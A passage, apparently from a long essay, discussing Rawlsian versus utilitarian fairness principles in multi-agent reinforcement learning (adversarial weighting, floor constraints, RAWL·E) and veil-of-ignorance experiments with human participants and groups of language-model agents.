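| 2 | 0.35 | Split | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.23 | Share | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.23 | Share | 5 | 5 |

From round 3 on, the returns are equal and the weights stop changing. As before, the weights must apply to the payoffs, not only to the choice of which copy goes downstream.

The full algorithm also gives the adversary a bonus for spreading its weights evenly, which steadies learning but slightly changes the solution. The adversary and the policy settle at an upstream weight of 1/3 and a mixture of share and split. If the returns were equal, the bonus would pull the weights back to one half each, and the policy would return to split. With a bonus of strength 1, and if we ignore a similar bonus for randomness in the policy, the policy chooses split about 12% of the time and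 the downstream farm averages 4.77 instead of 5. A weaker bonus brings the result closer to share.

Byeon and colleagues tested the method on a simulated crossroads, where one agent controls the lights and each of four roads has a return equal to minus its cars' waiting time. Like the downstream farmer, the roads are affected without acting. The worst road's return was −2,774 with a learner that maximized the average, −1,731 with a method that puts all the weight on whichever road is currently worst, and −1,387 with the adversary. A refined adversary, which also favours roads whose rewards tend to move with those of the worst one, reached −1,160. The worst road therefore did better when the other roads also got some weight than when it got all of it.

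In a similar test by Park and colleagues, more cars arrived from the north and south. Their program learned weights of 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west, without anyone telling it which roads were busy.

A builder can also decide in advance to give worse-off agents a milder priority. In *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020) sort the agents' expected returns from lowest to highest and give the lower ones larger weights. Equal weights give the average rule, and putting all the weight on the lowest return gives the worst-off rule. For two returns, weights of 3/4 on the lower and 1/4 on the higher give the formula of Buchak's cautious chooser. Each agent in their system has one network that optimizes the agent's own return and passes its suggestions to a second network, which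 optimizes the welfare of all agents.

In *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), an agent's weight falls smoothly as its expected return rises, and a number α sets how fast. The worst-off rule is the limit as α grows. At any finite α, the best policy doesn't always play share if it can randomize. A small chance of split raises the upstream farm's return by twice as much as it lowers the downstream farm's, which is still a net improvement when the two returns are nearly equal. The best policy plays split 62.5% of the time at α = 1 and about 6% at α = 10. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) lists a softened minimum among several ways to combine goals, and notes that in theory it should lead to less conservative policies than the strict worst-off rule.

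### What the worst-off rule costs in training

The adversary reacts to estimated returns, which are noisy. Once the policy in the table has learned to share, the weights change only by chance. If the upstream farm's measured returns fell behind the downstream farm's by a total of about 5 units over several rounds, the upstream weight would rise above 1/3 and the policy would return to split. A smaller λ makes this rarer but slows the adversary. Byeon and colleagues' bound on the number of samples grows with the number of roles, and halving the permitted error roughly quadruples it.

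Directly rewarding the lowest payoff in each episode can give an agent too little signal to learn from. In one of Park and colleagues' tests, an agent moves through four rooms that contain one item of the first type and three of the second. An agent trained to raise the lower of the two counts gets no useful signal until it has found both types in one episode. It collected an average of 0.64 items of the first type and 0.60 of the second, while their own method collected 0.96 and 2.88. An agent trained on the plain average also did better on both types, with 0.76 and 2.56.

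A role that nobody can help causes a different problem. If the river game had a third farm, on a dry side stream, that farm would get 0 whatever the upstream farmer did. The adversary would move its weight there, and because every option scores 0 for that farm, training would no longer favor share over take. Leximin, a common remedy, compares the second-lowest payoffs when the lowest are tied, so it selects share again. Zimmer and colleagues' sorted weights come close to leximin if each weight is far larger than the next. The builder could also measure each role's payoff against the highest that role could get, but would then have to work out that maximum.

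The worst-off rule can also impose large losses for small gains, which was Harsanyi's main complaint about it. In practice, the size of the losses depends on the game and the learner. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) studies ten agents who eat apples that grow only while a nearby river is clean. An agent gains 1 point of reward for each apple it eats and loses 1 each time it uses the cleaning beam. A language model writes one program that all ten agents run, and a second model rewrites the first model's instructions and tools to improve either the total reward or the lowest individual reward.

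| Model writing the program | Target | Total reward per step | Lowest individual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total | 3.20 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Lowest | 3.16 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Total | 3.12 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Lowest | 2.57 | 179 |

Averaged over two runs, aiming to raise the lowest reward reduced the total by about 1% with Gemini and about 18% with Sonnet. Gallego attributes the larger drop to Sonnet's difficulty in writing complicated coordination. In one case, a rival method that could change only the instructions produced a program under which all ten agents cleaned and none ate. They were equally badly off, and the total was −2.87 per step. This was a failure of the search, because the worst-off rule would have preferred idle agents, who would have had 0 each.

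When the target was the total reward, the programs made some agents clean all the time. When it was the lowest reward, the agents took turns cleaning in three of the four runs, and in the fourth they all switched between cleaning and eating at the same time. Taking turns doesn't make cleaning less unpleasant, but it divides the work among all the agents. In the river game, farmers who swap farms every season both do better with split than with share. An adversary that compares farmers over many seasons therefore leads to split, while one that compares farms leads to share. The builder has to decide which comparison matters, though the two are the same for people who never change places.

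### A floor as a constraint

The floor principle, a popular compromise when experimenters ask people to choose, maximizes the average provided that nobody falls below a set minimum. For a floor f, the training problem is to

maximize (J₁ + … + Jₙ)/n, subject to Jₖ ≥ f for every role k.

If the policy has to settle on a single option, the solutions in the river game are simple:

| Floor | Options that meet it | Best average among them |
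|---|---|---|
| 3 | Split, share | Split |
| 4 | Share | Share |
| 6 | None | No solution |

Gradient methods can handle such a constraint by penalizing any shortfall. The program raises the penalty while the downstream farm is below the floor and lowers it, though never below zero, while the farm is above. Suppose the floor is 4 and the policy starts with split. The farm is 1 short, so the penalty rises until share scores better. The farm then gets 5, which is 1 above the floor, so the penalty falls until split scores better again. Training can keep alternating like this, or settle on a policy that plays each option half the time.

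This mixture meets the constraint as written, because the downstream farm averages 4. The mixture's average payoff of 5.5 is also higher than share's 5. But the farm gets only 3 half the time, so it will fail if it needs 4 every season. In that case, the builder should constrain the shortfall within each episode, which is 3 for take, 1 for split and 0 for share. A surplus in one season can then no longer offset a shortfall in another, so the penalty per unit of shortfall never falls. Once it exceeds 1, share stays better than split.

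A floor avoids some of the worst-off rule's extreme trades. If share gave each farm only 3.01, a floor of 3 would still select split. A floor of 3.01 would select share and the upstream farm would lose 5.99, so a badly placed floor can still force an extreme trade. A very high penalty for falling below the floor is some warning of this. In this version, share wins only if the penalty exceeds 299 per unit of shortfall. A builder who capped the penalty at 10 would get split here, but would still get share in the original game with a floor of 4. The cap means the floor is no longer absolute, but in most applications that seems better than taking almost six units from one farm to give the other a hundredth of a unit.

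In *Beyond Scalar Welfare* (2026), Nguyen, Pham and colleagues enforce equity between individual agents with a penalty whose weight rises and falls during training. Their method sets a band around the average outcome and records how far each agent falls outside it. It then measures how much of this excess would have to move between agents to spread it evenly, and requires the expected amount to stay within a limit. Every few episodes, it raises the weight if the amount is over the limit. Each agent's learning signal includes a penalty for that agent's own excess. They also tried different caps on the weight and found little benefit above about 12 to 15.

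The measure misses some inequality. Two agents are always equally far from their average, so their excess is spread evenly and the measure is zero, even under take. The measure is also zero when half of a larger group gets 10 each and the other half gets 1 each. Nguyen and colleagues count only the excess above the band in one of their proofs. That version would detect the inequality in both cases, so it seems better.

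An agent can also be near the average without having enough. In one experiment, four agents competed for a single server. Adding the constraint to an existing learning method called COMA reduced the best-served agent's share of the server's time from 0.83 to 0.61, but raised the worst-served agent's share only from 0.00 to 0.03. The constraint reduced inequality mostly by lowering the highest share, so a builder who cares about the agent with almost nothing would do better to set a floor.

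### RAWL·E

The most explicit attempt to build a Rawlsian agent is RAWL·E, from Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri's *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2025). They name two earlier projects that put Rawlsian ethics into learning agents, one by Zimmer and colleagues and one by Balakrishnan, Bi and Soh (2022). Woodgate and colleagues study norms, which they define as behaviours that at least 90% of a society's agents have adopted.

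Four agents live on a grid with 12 berries. They can move, eat a berry or throw one to another agent, and they lose health at every step. An episode ends after 50 steps or when all the agents have died. In the first scenario, the capabilities harvest, short agents can see only the berries on the ground and tall agents only those in the trees. In the second, the allotment harvest, each agent can pick berries only on its own plot, and some plots grow more than others. An agent's well-being is the number of days it could still live on its health and the berries it carries.

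Each agent learns from its own rewards, adjusted for its effect on the worst-off. Finding a berry earns 0.8, as does eating one. An "ethics module" compares the lowest well-being in the society before and after each action, then adds 0.4 to the agent's reward if the lowest has risen or subtracts 0.4 if it has fallen. Elsewhere, the paper describes the penalty as applying when an agent could have raised the lowest well-being but did not.

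The comparison agents are ordinary reinforcement learners without the module. They earn 1.0 for eating or finding a berry, so that RAWL·E agents don't simply collect more reward. Both groups earn 0.5 for throwing a berry to someone. The table gives averages over 2,000 test episodes. Its capabilities figures come from the longer 2024 version of the paper.

| Measure | Capabilities, ordinary | Capabilities, RAWL·E | Allotment, ordinary | Allotment, RAWL·E |
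|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest well-being | 5.81 | 7.69 | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Inequality of well-being (0 is perfect equality) | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Total well-being | 35.25 | 37.05 | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.62 | 3.98 | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Episode length in steps | 38.07 | 40.50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The worst-off agent in RAWL·E societies had about a third more well-being in the first scenario and about half more in the second. These societies also used norms of throwing berries more often, such as throwing one when an agent's own health is high and a neighbour is doing badly. The differences in the fewest berries eaten by any agent were not statistically significant.

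The days of life are best read as a relative scale. Under the printed settings, agents start with 5.0 health and lose 0.01 per step, so they could live for 500 steps without eating. But some episodes ended before step 50 because every agent had died, so at least one of these settings must differ from the one used in the experiment.

A more serious limitation is that no group was rewarded for raising average well-being. Ordinary agents were rewarded for throwing berries but not for how the others fared. The results suggest that concern for others helps the worst-off in this experiment, but they can't separate Rawls's kind of concern from Harsanyi's, because giving a spare berry to a starving neighbour may well be right under both.

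The fixed bonus is also a rough version of the worst-off rule, since a tiny improvement earns as much as a large one. Suppose the upstream farmer in the river game received the upstream payoff plus a bonus for leaving the downstream farm with more than the 1 it gets from take. Any bonus above 1 would make split better than take, but no bonus would make share better than split, because both earn it.

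Woodgate and colleagues wrote concern for the lowest well-being into the reward of RAWL·E agents. The agents don't arrive at this principle from behind a veil, since each one observes its own height or plot and how everyone is doing. If the reward had used average well-being instead, the same learning algorithm would have trained the agents to follow Harsanyi's principle. Training with an adversary or a floor likewise only implements a principle that the builder has already chosen.

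## Asking people to choose the principle

A builder who doesn't want to pick the principle alone could ask people to choose it from behind a veil of ignorance. Iason Gabriel, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, proposed this in 2020 as a way of selecting principles for AI. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, including Gabriel, 2023) tested the idea and contrasts it with two other approaches. One collects people's intuitions about particular cases, as the Moral Machine survey did by asking the public what self-driving cars should do in life-and-death dilemmas, but intuitions conflict and may reflect prejudice. The other starts from a moral theory, such as utilitarianism, and works out what it implies for AI, which imposes that theory on everyone who rejects it. Because the veil is impartial, others have some reason to accept what people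 choose behind it, even if they don't share a moral theory.

Gabriel proposes choosing general principles rather than verdicts on cases. The public can debate a sentence such as "help the worst-off first" much more easily than a dataset of thousands of separate choices.

Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Rawls's principles already apply to some AI systems. Algorithms now help decide who gets bail, welfare, public housing or a loan. Gabriel thinks this makes them part of what Rawls called the basic structure of society, because they profoundly affect people's prospects and influence whether inequality builds up over many separate decisions. Rawls also held that citizens should be able to know and accept the principles behind such institutions, so a bank couldn't justify a credit-scoring system to the public by its private goals alone.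 What people would accept is partly an empirical question that experiments can help answer.

### The harvesting game

Weidinger and colleagues recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five online studies and analysed the choices of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees, each in a separate field. The fields ranged from sparse to dense, and a lot decided who got which. Participants expected a bonus that grew with the harvest from their own field. An AI assistant would add to the harvest in some of the fields, and the participant had to choose its principle:

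- The *maximizing principle* told the assistant to collect as many trees as possible. It then worked in the denser fields, where it could collect more.
- The *prioritizing principle* told the assistant to collect trees for the players who were "most disadvantaged at the start of the round". It then worked in the sparser fields.

Participants in the control group learned their field before choosing, while those behind the veil learned it only afterwards. The other three players were computer programs, but the instructions presented them as people in every study except the fourth.

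The maximizing principle is the average rule applied to trees, because the group's size is fixed. The prioritizing principle is close to the worst-off rule but not identical. In the third study, for example, the assistant mostly helped the two sparser fields, not only the sparsest one.

One participant's choice of principle was binding for all four fields. A participant behind the veil was therefore in much the same position as the controller that decides for every role and then receives the payoff of one role at random. Behind the veil, a participant who cared only about their expected bonus would choose the maximizing principle, because it brings in more trees overall. In the control group, such a participant would choose whichever principle helped their own field, so about half would choose the prioritizing principle. If everyone had cared only about their expected bonus, the veil would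 have made the prioritizing principle less popular, but in four of the five studies that principle became more popular.

| Study | What was distinctive | Participants analysed | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 209 | 9.3 | 2.7 to 37.6 |
| 2 | Larger sample, with a plan registered in advance | 776 | 2.6 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| 3 | Game played in real time | 707 | 2.2 | 1.2 to 4.0 |
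| 4 | Participants knew the other players were programs | 213 | 4.5 | 1.4 to 16.8 |
| 5 | Neutral labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | 196 | No significant effect | – |

The odds of a choice are the share of people who make it divided by the share who don't. If a quarter of one group and three quarters of another choose the same principle, their odds are 1/3 and 3, and the odds ratio is 9. Shares of 50% and 72% would give a ratio of 2.6. The two large studies probably best indicate the size of the effect. Study 1 had few participants and a very wide interval, so its ratio of 9.3 could easily be an overestimate.

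Study 3 presented the choice differently from the other studies. Participants watched videos of the assistant following each principle, then steered a figure around a small virtual field for 60 seconds. They saw no bar charts of the outcomes before choosing, so the effect doesn't depend on reading a chart.

However, the veil's effect may depend on describing the principles in words. In study 5, participants saw the bar charts without descriptions, and the veil made no significant difference. *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), a summary for the general public, describes the pattern as consistent across all five versions, but the paper itself doesn't support this for study 5. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to reason morally about a principle if it hasn't been put into words. Another explanation, less favorable to the veil, is that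 participants were partly persuaded by the wording. One description drew attention to disadvantaged players, while the other mentioned only trees. A fairer test might describe the maximizing principle in equally moral terms, for instance as doing the most good for the group as a whole.

### Choosing again with a known field

Rawls expected people to keep their principles after learning their place in society. To test this, the experimenters randomly assigned each participant a new field after the harvest, told them which one it was, and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The most informative answers came from participants whose original choice had helped them in the first field but would not help them in the new one.

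In study 2, 66% of the participants who had chosen the prioritizing principle behind the veil kept it when switching would have paid them more, compared with 30% in the control group. Among those who had chosen the maximizing principle, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group kept it when it no longer helped them. For the two principles together, the veil raised the odds of keeping one's choice by a factor of 8.6 in study 1, 3.8 in study 2 and 3.3 in study 3. Studies 4 and 5 found no significant difference.

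The gap between 66% and 30% is partly due to who was in each group. Participants in the control group who knew they had a sparse field could choose the prioritizing principle because it benefited them, and they had reason to drop it when it no longer did. Nobody behind the veil could choose it for that reason. The veil may therefore only have kept self-interested participants from being counted among the principle's supporters, without making anyone more committed to helping the disadvantaged. The result would still be useful to a builder who wants to know which principle people will keep accepting, but it is weaker evidence for Rawls than it first appears.

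Participants also had little to lose by keeping a principle, because the second round was hypothetical. Even in the first round, the experimenters paid everyone the maximum harvesting bonus of £1.50, although participants didn't know this when they chose.

### Fairness or caution

Someone might choose the prioritizing principle out of concern for whoever gets the sparse field, or out of fear of getting it themselves. To distinguish these motives, Weidinger and colleagues asked participants to explain their choices in their own words. Two raters, who didn't know which group each participant was in, marked the explanations that mentioned fairness, equality or equitability, and a third rater settled disagreements. Participants behind the veil gave such explanations more often in every study except the fourth.

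Among those behind the veil in study 1, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices, by a standard measure of statistical fit. Attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%, and political orientation for 2.5% or less. The researchers conclude that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness, and less by making them cautious.

The comparison is biased towards fairness, though. Participants explained themselves after choosing, and someone who has just helped the worst-off will naturally call that fair, even if their real worry was their own harvest. One participant wrote that, not knowing which field they would get, they "might as well make it more fair for everyone", which could express either motive. The measure of risk attitude came from a general questionnaire with no questions about this choice. The two attitudes also overlap. *Biases in choices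 about fairness* cites studies in which people who were more averse to risk also tended to be more averse to inequality.

Neither explanation fits Study 4 well. Participants knew that the other players were programs, so there was nobody to be fair to, yet the veil still made the prioritizing principle more popular. Attitude to risk didn't explain much either, accounting for 8.9% of the variation, against 29.8% for mentions of fairness. Perhaps some participants were being fair out of habit, or were responding to the wording.

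Schildberg-Hörisch used a more direct test in 2010, in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?* It compares a choice behind the veil that affects other people with one that affects only the chooser. In the river game, one could offer somebody a choice between a certain 5 and a coin toss that pays 9 or 3, with no other farmer involved. A person who picks the certain 5 is being cautious. A person who takes the coin toss when alone, but prefers share when a second farmer would get the other payoff, must care about the second farmer or about equality between them. Schildberg-Hörisch found that people gave the worst-off position more priority when their choice affected others. Caution alone can't explain this difference, although it may explain part of what people choose in either case.

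### Groups that could choose a floor

The harvesting game offered only two principles, so it couldn't show whether people would prefer a compromise, which earlier experiments had offered. In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) tested two predictions they drew from Rawls: that people behind a veil would agree unanimously on a principle, and that it would be the difference principle. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reports a larger series of experiments with students in the United States, Canada and Poland.

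Each group of five students considered four principles for distributing income: the worst-off rule, the average rule, the floor principle, and a limited gap, which gives the highest average once the difference between the richest and the poorest is within a set limit. The students could also propose principles of their own. The basic experiment went as follows:

1. The students read about the principles, ranked them and passed a test on them.
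2. Each student made four practice choices. A principle selected an income distribution, and the student drew a slip from a bag to find out which income class they belonged to. They received $1 for every $10,000 of income, and the slip also showed what they would have received under the other principles.
3. The group discussed which principle to adopt. Discussions typically lasted about 25 minutes.
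4. The group voted by secret ballot and needed unanimity. If the students agreed, the experimenters used their principle to select a distribution and gave each student a random place in it. If they didn't agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

One of the practice examples shows how the principles differ. The averages in this table assume that the five income classes, from richest to poorest, contain 5%, 10%, 50%, 25% and 10% of the population. These are the proportions given in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the experiment with AI agents.

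| Distribution | Richest class | Poorest class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,000 | $12,000 | $20,750 |
| 2 | $28,000 | $13,000 | $19,150 |
| 3 | $31,000 | $14,000 | $19,850 |
| 4 | $21,000 | $15,000 | $18,050 |

The average rule selects distribution 1 and the worst-off rule selects distribution 4. A floor of $14,000 selects distribution 3. Compared with distribution 3, distribution 4 has a lowest income $1,000 higher but an average $1,800 lower.

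In the basic experiment, 23 of the 34 groups chose the floor principle, two chose a limited gap, one chose the average rule and one chose the worst-off rule. The other seven failed to agree. They were all in Poland, where the experimenters had mistakenly stopped the discussion after five minutes and didn't let groups try again after a failed vote. Of the 81 groups that chose a principle across all versions of the experiment, 63 chose the floor principle, 10 the average rule, 7 a limited gap and only 1 the worst-off rule.

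The students' discussions suggest why. They didn't want anybody to starve, but they also wanted people to be able to get rich. One student wanted everybody to have "the basic things" and added, "After that I don't really care." Another hoped to be rich without "the feeling that there are people hungry".

Many of the students also feared that a high floor would discourage work. That worry is sensible in a real economy, and it applied in some later versions of the experiment, where students earned their money. But in the basic version a lottery assigned incomes and nobody had to work, so the students seem to have been thinking about society at large and not only about the lottery. The worry wouldn't apply to a simulated game whose payoffs don't depend on anybody's motivation, so a builder shouldn't assume that people would want the same principle there.

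Groups that agreed on a floor also differed over how high to set it. The average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American universities, slightly above the $10,000 poverty level that Frohlich and Oppenheimer had in mind. In Poland it was about $19,700. Individual groups' floors ranged from $2,000 to $24,000. As in the river game, a small change in the floor can change which option the principle selects, so members of a group that unanimously adopted it could still disagree about what to do.

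Frohlich and Oppenheimer varied the experiment to see whether the result would hold. In one version, students received a $40 credit and chose a principle for distributing losses from it. The experimenters expected this to make the worst outcome more frightening, but 5 of the 16 groups chose the average rule, and the other 11 chose the floor principle. In the basic version, 1 of the 27 groups that reached agreement had chosen the average rule. Another version used practice distributions with lower floors and higher ceilings, and 6 of 8 groups chose the floor principle.

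In the versions that included work, students corrected spelling mistakes in difficult passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, and taxes then redistributed their earnings. They chose a principle before they knew the task, so they couldn't tell how well they would do at it. Of the 18 groups, 15 chose the floor principle, and 3 of those 15 also limited the gap. The floor principle was the most common choice in every version, although some versions had too few groups for a precise estimate.

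### Random roles in dictator games

In all these experiments, people chose a rule for a whole group, whereas the choice of a copy that trains on its own return counts only when it is upstream. The closest human counterpart is the dictator game with uncertain roles. In an ordinary dictator game, one player decides how much money each of two players gets, and the other has no move, much like the downstream farmer. When roles are uncertain, both players decide as though they were the dictator, and a random draw then determines whose decision counts.

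In *The role of role uncertainty in modified dictator games*, Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2008) gave players three kinds of action. A selfish action paid the dictator the most. A generous action paid the dictator less but raised the total payoff, as split does compared with take. A spiteful action paid the dictator less and also lowered the total.

| Action | Roles known | Roles uncertain |
|---|---|---|
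| Selfish | 69% | 35% |
| Generous | 20% | 64% |
| Spiteful | 11% | 1% |

The earlier calculation with hidden roles showed that a purely selfish player should ignore the lottery. Misunderstanding of the payoffs probably doesn't explain why participants chose generously. In a further treatment that began with a test of understanding, 93% understood the payoffs, and the generous action was still the most common.

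People therefore respond to random roles in a way that a copy with the own-return update doesn't. They may reason like homo moralis and ask what would happen if the other player chose as they do. The lottery may also make them imagine being the player without a move. Or they may enjoy being generous and be more willing to do it when there is only an even chance that they will have to pay.

The last explanation implies that people's generosity depends on how likely their decision is to count. Mesa-Vázquez, Rodriguez-Lara and Urbano (2021), in *Standard vs random dictator games*, found that it does. They also found that people were less generous when the instructions gave the probability that their choice would count than when the instructions gave the probability that it wouldn't. Neither finding fits someone who weighs only the final payoffs, because changing the probability scales the expected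 gains and losses from every option equally.

Iriberri and Rey-Biel warn experimenters against using uncertain roles to measure how much people care about each other. They classified 74% of participants as wanting to maximize total welfare when roles were uncertain, but only 21% when roles were known. The veil is meant to change what people choose, so this isn't a defect for someone who wants an impartial choice. But it shows how much of the impartiality can disappear when the veil is removed. Many people who would choose split before the draw would probably choose take if they knew they were upstream. A builder who trained a policy to imitate people would get quite different behaviour depending on whether those people knew their roles.

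### Why the results differ

Another well-known result appears to contradict the harvesting studies. In 2019, Huang, Greene and Bazerman had people think about specific moral dilemmas from behind a veil, without knowing which of those affected they would be. They reported that this made people's later judgements more utilitarian.

But the worst-off rule often can't settle dilemmas about saving lives. Suppose a hospital can save either nine patients or one other patient. Somebody behind the veil has a 9/10 chance of surviving if the hospital saves the nine and a 1/10 chance if it saves the one. At least one patient dies in either case, so the lowest payoff is the same and the worst-off rule gives no reason to prefer either option. The average rule clearly favours saving the nine. In the harvesting game, however, the assistant can improve the worst position, but only by collecting fewer trees.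 The same person could save the nine patients and choose the prioritizing principle without being inconsistent.

Differences in the options offered also help reconcile the harvesting studies with those of Frohlich and Oppenheimer. Participants in the harvesting game could not choose a decent minimum for everybody and as many trees as possible beyond that. Someone who wanted this might well have chosen the prioritizing principle as the closer option, because the worst field was severely disadvantaged. A majority for that principle is therefore compatible with the finding that only one group in 81 chose the worst-off rule when a floor was available. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing such mixed principles.

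The experiments also differ in what people know about their chances. In the harvesting game, players faced a random draw among four fields. The student groups knew that a lottery would assign their incomes, but they didn't know which distributions the experimenters might use. Their ignorance was closer to Rawls's veil, yet they didn't adopt his rule. A floor already protected them from the outcomes they feared, so they saw little reason to give up more of the average. Frohlich and Oppenheimer had expected something like this from a model by the economists Roger Howe and John Roemer, in which moderately risk-averse people settle on a floor.

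The stakes in these experiments were all far lower than those Rawls had in mind. A bonus of £1.50, or even a credit of $40, can't make an outcome intolerable. Nor can it make an extra pound much more valuable to the player in the sparse field than to the player in the dense one, so the standard reason for being cautious with large sums hardly applies. Because being fair costs little and the worst outcome is easy to bear, the experiments may overstate how generous people would be in a choice about their livelihoods and understate how cautious they would be.

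The students already preferred the floor principle before their groups decided, so discussion probably mattered less than one might expect in groups that needed unanimity. Such groups have a reason to compromise, and the floor principle is an obvious compromise between the average rule and the worst-off rule. On a scale where first place is worth 30 points and last place 0, the floor principle's average score was 24.2 before the decision and 26.0 afterwards. The average rule's score went from 16.4 to 16.0.

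The effect of wording is harder to judge. Neutral labels seem to have weakened the effect of the veil in the harvesting game. When Frohlich and Oppenheimer removed every mention of justice from their instructions, four of six groups still chose the floor principle and the other two chose the average rule. But those instructions explained in words what each principle did, while study 5 left participants to work this out from a chart. Huang and colleagues thought the veil needs "a kind of spontaneous 'microphilosophizing'" to have an effect. If they are right, a builder who shows people only tables of payoffs may learn little about the principles they would endorse after some thought.

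### What a majority can justify

Frohlich and Oppenheimer make the boldest case for experiments of this kind, arguing that if people with different backgrounds reach the same decision under impartial conditions, that decision has some claim to be fair. In their view, Harsanyi and Rawls reached different conclusions partly because each relied on his own judgement, and no single person can imagine how a varied group would weigh everybody's interests.

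The researchers checked whether the students' backgrounds explained the result. Polish and North American students differed in age, attitudes and reasons for taking part, yet their groups made similar choices. Background factors accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how highly individual students initially ranked the floor principle. This makes it less likely that the result reflects a local prejudice, although university students in three countries are still a narrow sample.

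A laboratory veil also hides only the result of a draw. Participants still know their politics, their religion and how well they expect to do in life. One student objected to a proposal because they planned to be "making a hell of a lot of money when I'm over fifty". Rawls objected that a thin veil leaves widespread prejudices in place, and so does drawing lots for incomes.

A vote also cannot show that Harsanyi or Rawls was wrong about what it is rational to choose, since most people might reason badly. The students did not clearly vote against Harsanyi's view, because the experiment represented it as maximizing average income. He wanted to maximize average utility, which can favour an income floor when the payoffs are money. The experiments did not test Rawls's priority of liberty, because neither trees nor dollars can stand in for freedom of religion. Weidinger and colleagues accept that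 their evidence can inform the moral debate but not settle it.

A majority's choice can show that ordinary people understand a principle, prefer it when they have no stake in the answer, and mostly keep it when it leaves them worse off. Gabriel's argument about public justification requires roughly this. The harvesting studies provide fairly good evidence of this among British adults when an assistant divides a small benefit among four players and the only alternative is to maximize the total. They are much weaker evidence about an algorithm that recommends who gets parole, where liberty is at stake and the people most affected may be missing from the sample.

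Agreeing to a principle is also different from having others choose it for you. If the two farmers adopt share before they draw lots for the farms, the builder can remind the upstream farmer of that agreement. If a thousand strangers adopt it in an online study, the upstream farmer can reply that nobody asked the people who live on the river. The builder would then have to defend share on its merits, and the vote could at most add some assurance that the defence doesn't appeal only to those who gain from it.

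## Asking language models to choose the principle

A builder can run a veil of ignorance experiment on a language model in minutes, while experiments with people take months. The builder describes the options, states that the model's future position is unknown, and asks it to choose a principle. This procedure works quite differently from training with random roles, although the two look similar.

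In training, each draw of roles can change the weights, so the policy comes to reflect what each role is worth. Answering a question doesn't change a finished model's weights, and the model gets no water whichever option it names. Its response to the sentence "you don't know which farm you will get", as to any other text, depends on what it learned earlier from other people's writing and from its developer's later training.

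The model's answer doesn't bind it either. A model that recommends share in one conversation may still choose take when a program puts it upstream in the next.

### Repeating the group experiment

Deck and colleagues repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with groups of AI agents told to behave like college students. The agents ranked the four principles, made the practice choices, discussed the principles in turns and voted by secret ballot. Their earnings existed only as a bank balance in the prompt. The agents took no comprehension test and couldn't propose principles of their own.

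The main experiment used three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. Further runs used three Chinese models (from the DeepSeek, ChatGLM and Qwen families) and three other US models (gpt-oss-120B and two versions of Grok), or varied the language of the agents' instructions. The table shows how many groups chose each principle.

| Groups | Floor principle | Worst-off rule | Average rule | Limited gap | No agreement |
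|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| AI agents, main experiment | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Chinese models | 15 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| US models | 21 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Instructions in English | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Instructions in Mandarin | 27 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Instructions in Spanish | 17 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

In the main experiment, 29 of 33 AI groups chose the floor principle, compared with 23 of 34 student groups. Deck and colleagues conclude that the AI groups were more uniform, but part of the difference comes from the seven Polish groups whose discussions the original experimenters cut short. Among groups that reached agreement, 29 of 30 AI groups and 23 of 27 student groups chose the floor principle.

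The choice of model made a much larger difference. With the Chinese models, the worst-off rule was almost as popular as the floor principle. If the floor in the river game is 3, these two principles lead to different choices, share and split. Three Chinese and three US models are too few to attribute the difference to culture, and they differ in many other ways. The US models also varied among themselves. In the main experiment, none of Gemini's groups chose the worst-off rule, while four groups of the other US models did.

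Changing the language mostly affected whether the agents agreed. Only 17 Spanish-language groups chose the floor principle, compared with 30 in English, but 15 of the Spanish groups reached no agreement. Of the 19 that agreed, 17 chose the floor. The Spanish-language agents started with more varied preferences and kept more of that variety during the discussion.

Deck and colleagues warn against "translation hacking", meaning adjusting such design choices until the agents give the desired result. A builder who already favoured share could find support for it by switching models. Fixing the models and languages in advance, and reporting every variant, would at least make this harder.

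### Choosing between societies

In *Fairness Behind the Veil* (2025), Dong, Ma and colleagues asked four open models to choose between societies with two income groups. The models were told they would be randomly assigned to one of the groups. The last three columns of this table use the earlier formula for risk aversion to give the certain income that somebody would value as much as an equal chance of getting either income. All amounts are in thousands of dollars.

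| Society | High income | Low income | Average | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 55 | 31.6 | 18.2 | 11.9 |
| B | 60 | 30 | 45 | 42.4 | 40.0 | 35.1 |
| C | 50 | 35 | 42.5 | 41.8 | 41.2 | 39.4 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

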